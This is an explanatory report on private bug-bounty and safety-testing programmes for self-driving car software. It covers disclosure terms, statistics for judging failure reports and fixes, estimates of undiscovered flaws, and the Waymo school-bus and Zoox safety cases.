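An agreement for testing a driving stack should contain the terms below. The 90-day period follows ASRG's standard window, and the other periods are matters of judgement.

1. The company lists the cars, computers, simulators and recordings that researchers may use. It authorises tests of how the car drives as well as tests of its security.
2. The company gives up its own legal claims over permitted work, including claims under the CFAA and the DMCA, and makes the same promise on behalf of its parent company and subsidiaries. It obtains written consent from suppliers whose code the researchers will see.
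3. An honest mistake does not end the protection if the researcher stops and reports it promptly. The company may withdraw access at any time, but work done before then remains protected.
4. Researchers send a short warning within seven days of finding a flaw that affects systems outside the test. They can provide the full evidence later.
5. Researchers may publish 90 days after reporting a flaw. The company can extend this once, by up to 90 days, if it shows that a fix is under way and explains how it is protecting people in the meantime. Researchers keep back any ready-to-use attack until the fix has reached most cars, or for a further 90 days at most.
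6. If the company rejects a report as invalid or out of scope, the researcher may publish it after 14 days, unless the company explains why doing so would put people at risk.
7. The company tells affected suppliers about a confirmed flaw within 14 days, asks them to alert their other customers and credits the researcher if the researcher wishes.
8. Researchers may speak to regulators, their own lawyers and an agreed mediator at any time, without asking the company first.
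9. Researchers may warn others early if a flaw is likely to injure someone before the normal publication date.

The last term needs a clear procedure, because a vague exception would either frighten researchers into silence or allow almost any flaw to become public. The company should provide a 24-hour emergency contact. A researcher who sees an imminent danger would immediately alert the contact and the regulator. The company would then have 48 hours to fix the flaw or keep its cars away from places where the flaw could cause harm. If it did neither, the researcher could warn the public. The warning should explain what the car does and how to avoid harm, without giving instructions for causing it.

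Some dangers are too urgent for a 48-hour wait. If a researcher saw robotaxis still passing stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it, the agreement should let the researcher tell the school district the same day. The warning wouldn't help attackers, and the district could alert its drivers and pupils before the next school run.

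## Judging the reports and what a clean result shows

An invited researcher reports that, in the company's simulator, the car pulled across a cyclist's path in three runs out of ten. The best estimate of the failure rate in that scene is 30 per cent, but with only ten runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, is roughly 7 to 65 per cent. Staff have to decide whether the failure is real, how serious it is and, later, whether a fix has worked. When the programme ends, the company also has to judge how much its researchers missed.

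### Checking a single report

The same scene can end differently from one run to the next, because modules exchange messages at slightly different moments and simulated road users react to the car. Staff should therefore load the researcher's software version, map and settings, and repeat the scene unchanged before they vary anything. They also need enough repeats to catch an infrequent failure. If the true failure rate is 7 per cent, ten reruns will show no failure about half the time, so rejecting the report after ten clean runs would often be a mistake. The company would need 42 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

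Good recordings make this work much quicker. In a 2025 letter to Waymo about school buses, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, NHTSA asked for video of each incident from 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it. It also asked for a synchronised view of the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users and everyone's speed. A company's simulator could export the same video and data with every failed run, so that staff could look for the first output that went wrong.

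Researchers who use a fuzzing tool may submit 200 failing scenes that all have the same cause. Staff can group the scenes by the first wrong output, replace that output with the correct one and run each scene again. Scenes that stop failing after the same correction probably share a cause. If a scene still fails after the fault is fixed, either it has a different cause or the fix is incomplete. The company should pay for that scene as a new finding in both cases, or researchers will have little reason to test its fixes.

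#### Rating severity

A driving failure is more serious if the car often meets the conditions that cause it. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how to include this frequency in a risk estimate. For each scenario, an assessor multiplies how often it arises by the chance of a crash and the harm a crash would cause, then adds up the results for all the conditions in which the car may drive.

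If the cyclist scene arises once every 100,000 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets it 20 times a week. Waymo's cars were covering about that weekly distance in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At a failure rate of 30 per cent, the fleet would fail six times a week, but the interval of 7 to 65 per cent allows anything from about one failure to 13. More simulator runs would narrow that range. Researchers usually lack the company's road data, which is needed to estimate how often the scene arises.

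Staff should rate the harm that could plausibly have followed, even if nobody got hurt. In its recall filing on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that the fault had caused no collisions. But in one incident that the Austin Independent School District described to Waymo, a car drove past a stopped bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025)). A scale that counted only actual injuries would rate that incident no higher than passing an empty bus.

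#### Confirming the fix

If the car failed three times in ten runs before an update and never in ten runs after it, the improvement could still be luck. If the update had changed nothing and the three failures were spread at random over the 20 runs, all three would occur in the first ten about 10.5 per cent of the time. With 30 clean runs after the update, that chance drops to 1.2 per cent. Even then the fix may be only partial, because a car that still fails on average once in 20 runs has about a 21 per cent chance of completing 30 without a failure.

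The company should also keep some failing scenes hidden from the engineers who retrain the model, because a model can learn to handle the exact cyclist in the report and still fail when the cyclist is two metres further to the left. Staff should also rerun scenes that the old version handled well, in case the new version handles any of them worse.

### Whether Waymo's school-bus fix worked

Waymo found it hard to fix its cars' response to a much simpler rule, which is to stop for a school bus and stay stopped. Its cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature caused no known trouble of this kind until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly register its own stopped car as blocking the bus and set off while the bus's stop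 arm was still out.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's cars have the new software |
| 22 September | A Waymo in Atlanta drives round a stopped bus near pupils who are getting off; Waymo later dates its first known case of the fault to the same day |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a media report of the Atlanta incident |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent fix |
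| 5–17 November | Waymo updates the affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo passes a bus in Austin after a wrong answer from remote staff |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix was adequate |

Five of Austin's 19 violations came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. The district told Waymo the updates were clearly not working and demanded that it keep its cars off the road during school travel hours. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but would not suspend service, because it believed the fix was sufficient (Axios, *Waymo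 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than they seem. Waymo didn't finish updating its cars until 17 November, so some of the violations may have involved the old software. In its December letter, NHTSA asked for the software version in each incident, which would settle the point. Violations after 17 November are better evidence, and School Transportation News reported that the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January.

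At least one later violation involved a different error, the remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and four others had driven past by the time the agent replied, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, but fixing the priority-vehicle feature would not have corrected the agent's answer. Someone who counted violations without checking their causes might wrongly conclude that the original fault had returned.

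#### What the second inquiry has established

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. It found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, and it will now look for their causes (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The agency has not concluded that the fix failed.

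The cars may have improved even if most incidents happened after the update. Only about nine weeks passed between the broad release of the faulty software and the end of the update, while the later period may have been much longer. In an invented example with 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of term, 60 per cent of incidents would have come after the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. A complete fix for every cause would have brought the rate to zero, so such figures would suggest a partial fix, a second cause or both.

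Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures, because NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The same article quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March. That is some evidence of improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation, as Waymo's first known case showed. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its school buses, and a district without them could miss many violations.

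Comparisons with human drivers have a similar gap, because they don't give the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars or human drivers pass illegally. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, and Waymo accounts for a tiny share of them. But Travis Pickford of the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept repeating the violation. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate Waymo's rate.

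### Estimating the flaws nobody found

To estimate how many flaws remain after a private programme, a company can have two teams search the same software separately and compare their lists. For example, team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds ten, and four are on both lists. Team B has found a third of team A's flaws. If it had the same chance of finding every flaw, its ten should also be about a third of the total, so the total is about 30:

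(12 × 10)/4 = 30

Together the teams have found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves an estimated 12 unfound. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some fish, release them and check what share of a later catch is marked.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 28, with an approximate 95 per cent range of 18 to 41, where 18 is the number of flaws already found. One more shared flaw would have cut the original estimate from 30 to 24, and one fewer would have raised it to 40. If the teams had shared no flaws, the formula would have given no answer.

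#### When the estimate is too low

The estimate covers only flaws that the teams could have found. If both teams specialise in breaking into onboard computers, the 30 flaws may all be software vulnerabilities, and the planner may contain another 30 that neither team could have found. The real total would then be 60, with 42 unfound instead of 12. The company couldn't tell this from the results, because similar skills make the teams' lists overlap more, which makes the search look more complete.

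Teams with different skills can still produce an estimate that is too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 15 easy flaws that each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding, and 45 hard ones that each team has a 5 per cent chance of finding. On average, each team will find about 11 flaws, and they will share between five and six, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 23 instead of the true 60. The browser data in Atefi and colleagues suggest that real flaws also vary in how easy they are to find, so a company should generally treat the estimate as a minimum.

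#### When the estimate is too high

Anything that keeps teams from reporting the same flaw has the opposite effect. If a company tells one team to test the cameras and the other to test the planner, the teams will find few of the same flaws, however thoroughly they search. Ordinary bounty rules also reduce the overlap. They pay only for the first report of a flaw, so people may not submit one they think someone else has found.

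Fixing a flaw quickly also leaves other researchers less time to rediscover it. Atefi and colleagues found that Chromium's developers took an average of 12 days to patch flaws in development releases, compared with 81 days in stable ones. A low rediscovery rate in development releases therefore can't show on its own that many flaws remained.

Mistakes in grouping reports also distort the result. If staff fail to notice that differently staged scenes have the same cause, and so count two shared flaws instead of four, the estimated total doubles to 60. A company that wants a useful estimate should give both teams the same unchanged software version, keep them from comparing notes, pay both for shared flaws, and count causes rather than scenes.

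### What it means to find nothing

If a car completes 300 independent runs of a scenario without failing, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in those conditions is below about 1 per cent. This upper limit is the value of *p* at which 300 clean runs would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05

Solving the equation gives *p* = 0.00994. For large numbers of runs, a good shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs.

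The runs have to be independent, though. If the 300 runs are 30 scenes repeated ten times each, and every repeat of a scene turns out the same way, the company has only 30 results, and the limit on the failure rate is about 10 per cent. The result also applies only to the conditions tested, so 300 clean runs with cyclists in daylight don't show how often the system fails with cyclists in heavy rain.

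Researchers in a bounty choose scenes they expect to go wrong, so a clean result in 1,000 of them would be encouraging but would not give a failure rate for ordinary driving. To calculate that rate, the company would have to weight each scene by how common it is in traffic, as Liu and colleagues did with simulated crashes, and add the ordinary scenes researchers had no reason to test.

A clean bounty also means little if the researchers were unlikely to find the flaw. Before a programme starts, a company might put the chance that its stack has a particular severe flaw at 50 per cent. In the earlier coverage example, ten well-equipped researchers had an 89 per cent chance of finding such a flaw. If they don't find it, the company should lower its estimate to about 10 per cent. Ten people who had only filmed the car from the street had an 18 per cent chance, so if they don't find it, the estimate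 should fall only to about 45 per cent. Both groups could truthfully report that ten researchers had found no severe flaws.

### What bounties tend to miss

#### Rare road events

In 2026 Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes (NHTSA). Waymo also issued a recall that year because its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, but was still developing a permanent remedy (NHTSA).

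A researcher can stage smoke or a flood on a closed track only if they think of testing it, and they are very unlikely to encounter such a rare event on the road. If an event occurs once every ten million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will encounter it about every five weeks, while a researcher who borrows a car for 1,000 miles has a one in 10,000 chance. A company should therefore search its fleet logs for unusual events and give the best examples to invited researchers as starting points.

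#### Faults that arrive with updates

A clean result applies only to the software version tested. A bounty that ended in July 2025 could have tested Waymo's response to school buses thoroughly and correctly found nothing wrong, because the release that triggered the fault came in August. A company can save the scenes from every valid report and run them on each new release, but this mostly catches old faults that return. Finding a new fault like Waymo's before release requires testing features that the engineers didn't intend to change.

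#### Failures across a fleet

In April 2026, Waymo recorded five cases in a single day of its cars in Phoenix passing ramp-closure signs and entering freeway construction zones. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of planned closures. On 18 May, however, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

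Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they encounter the same traffic cones. A researcher with one borrowed car might find the mistake but couldn't show how many other cars would repeat it before the company stepped in. Testing that would require simulating the whole fleet, including the map updates that warn other cars and the staff who decide when to close a route.

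#### Remote assistance

A company could look for mistakes like the one behind the January school-bus incident by sending its remote agents realistic test questions during normal shifts, including some about buses that other traffic is ignoring. The agents should not know which questions are tests, and no real car should act on their answers. If a team answered all 300 of 300 independent test questions correctly, its error rate for questions of that kind would probably be below 1 per cent.

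### The evidence Zoox used for its launch

Because a bounty leaves so much uncovered, a company needs other evidence before it carries passengers in a driverless car. In August 2026, Zoox described its approach, which aims to make its robotaxi significantly safer than a human driver in the conditions it was designed for (Zoox, 2026). Its engineers identify possible faults in hardware, software and operations, estimate the risk from each one, and add the risks together to predict the number of miles between collisions, injuries and deaths. Zoox uses this prediction to decide whether to release software that affects safety (The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026)).

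The estimate draws on simulation, closed-course tests and road driving. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, told Axios that the company had to rely more on analysis than on driving many miles. Its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so Zoox could not collect millions of supervised miles in the same kind of car, as Waymo did. It started with a small fleet and compared the results with its predictions. Hommes said that after three million miles, Zoox had quite high confidence in those predictions. Zoox also compared its predicted safety with US crash data, which it adjusted for the roads and conditions where its cars operate.

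Three million miles are enough to check predictions about minor collisions, but not about deaths. If Zoox predicted one death every 100 million miles and the true risk were ten times higher, it would still have a 74 per cent chance of driving three million miles without one. Its predictions about the rarest and worst outcomes therefore depend heavily on its simulations and assumptions. Axios pointed out that the published framework is not an independent certification, though it gives regulators and academics something concrete to examine.

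A sum of risks also includes only the hazards that someone has identified. Zoox published its framework three weeks after the smoke recall, which covered its entire fleet. It is unclear whether Zoox had left smoke out of its estimate or underestimated its risk. A private bounty could help with both problems, since researchers could report a hazard missing from the estimate or correct a risk already in it by showing that the car fails more often than expected. A bounty with no findings would change the total very little.

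### Why outsiders can't weigh a private programme

A company that runs a private bounty chooses the researchers, decides what they may test and usually controls what they publish. It can therefore create a good impression without making a false statement. For instance, if it runs four separate rounds, each with a 50 per cent chance of finding a severe flaw, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one round finds none. The company could then announce only that round.

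A long list of severe findings is no easier to interpret than a clean result. The driving stack might be poor, or the company might have hired excellent researchers and given them a good simulator. Judging companies by the number of findings alone would penalise those that search seriously. To judge a programme fairly, outsiders need to know how thoroughly the researchers searched as well as what they found.

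| Figure to publish | What it helps outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| People invited, people who took part, and their specialities | Whether the group could find more than one kind of flaw |
| Hours spent on each part of the system | Whether finding nothing reflects a real search |
| Access level and software version | Which flaws were within reach, and which version the result describes |
| Runs completed and the conditions tested | How low a failure rate the clean runs support, and where |
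| Reports by severity, with valid, duplicate and rejected reports counted separately | What the group found and how much its work overlapped |
| Distinct causes behind the valid reports | Whether 50 reports describe 50 flaws or one |
| Time to protect the public, time to fix and results of later tests | How quickly the company reduced the danger and whether the fix lasted |

The company should report the time it took to protect the public separately from the time it took to fix the flaw. After the May freeway incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day but didn't finish updating its driverless cars until 29 June. With the school-bus fault, it kept its cars in service, and 56 days passed between the first known case and the end of the update. Time to fix alone would make the freeway response look about two weeks faster, but would omit the bigger difference, which is that Waymo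 moved its cars away from the danger while it worked on the freeway problem.

A company can publish all of these figures without revealing source code, model weights or a working attack. In a very small programme, a list of specialities could identify the participants, so the company might have to group some specialities together. It can also delay publishing details of an unfixed flaw while still counting it in the totals.

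A company could publish the figures from successful rounds and hide the rest. It should therefore announce each round before it starts, with the software version, the planned hours and a date for the results, and publish the totals whatever the researchers find. An outside auditor could check the totals against the original reports and interview researchers whose reports the company rejected. NHTSA can compel answers and seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that withholds them. Readers of a bounty announcement have no such power, so they depend on what the company agreed to disclose before it knew the result.
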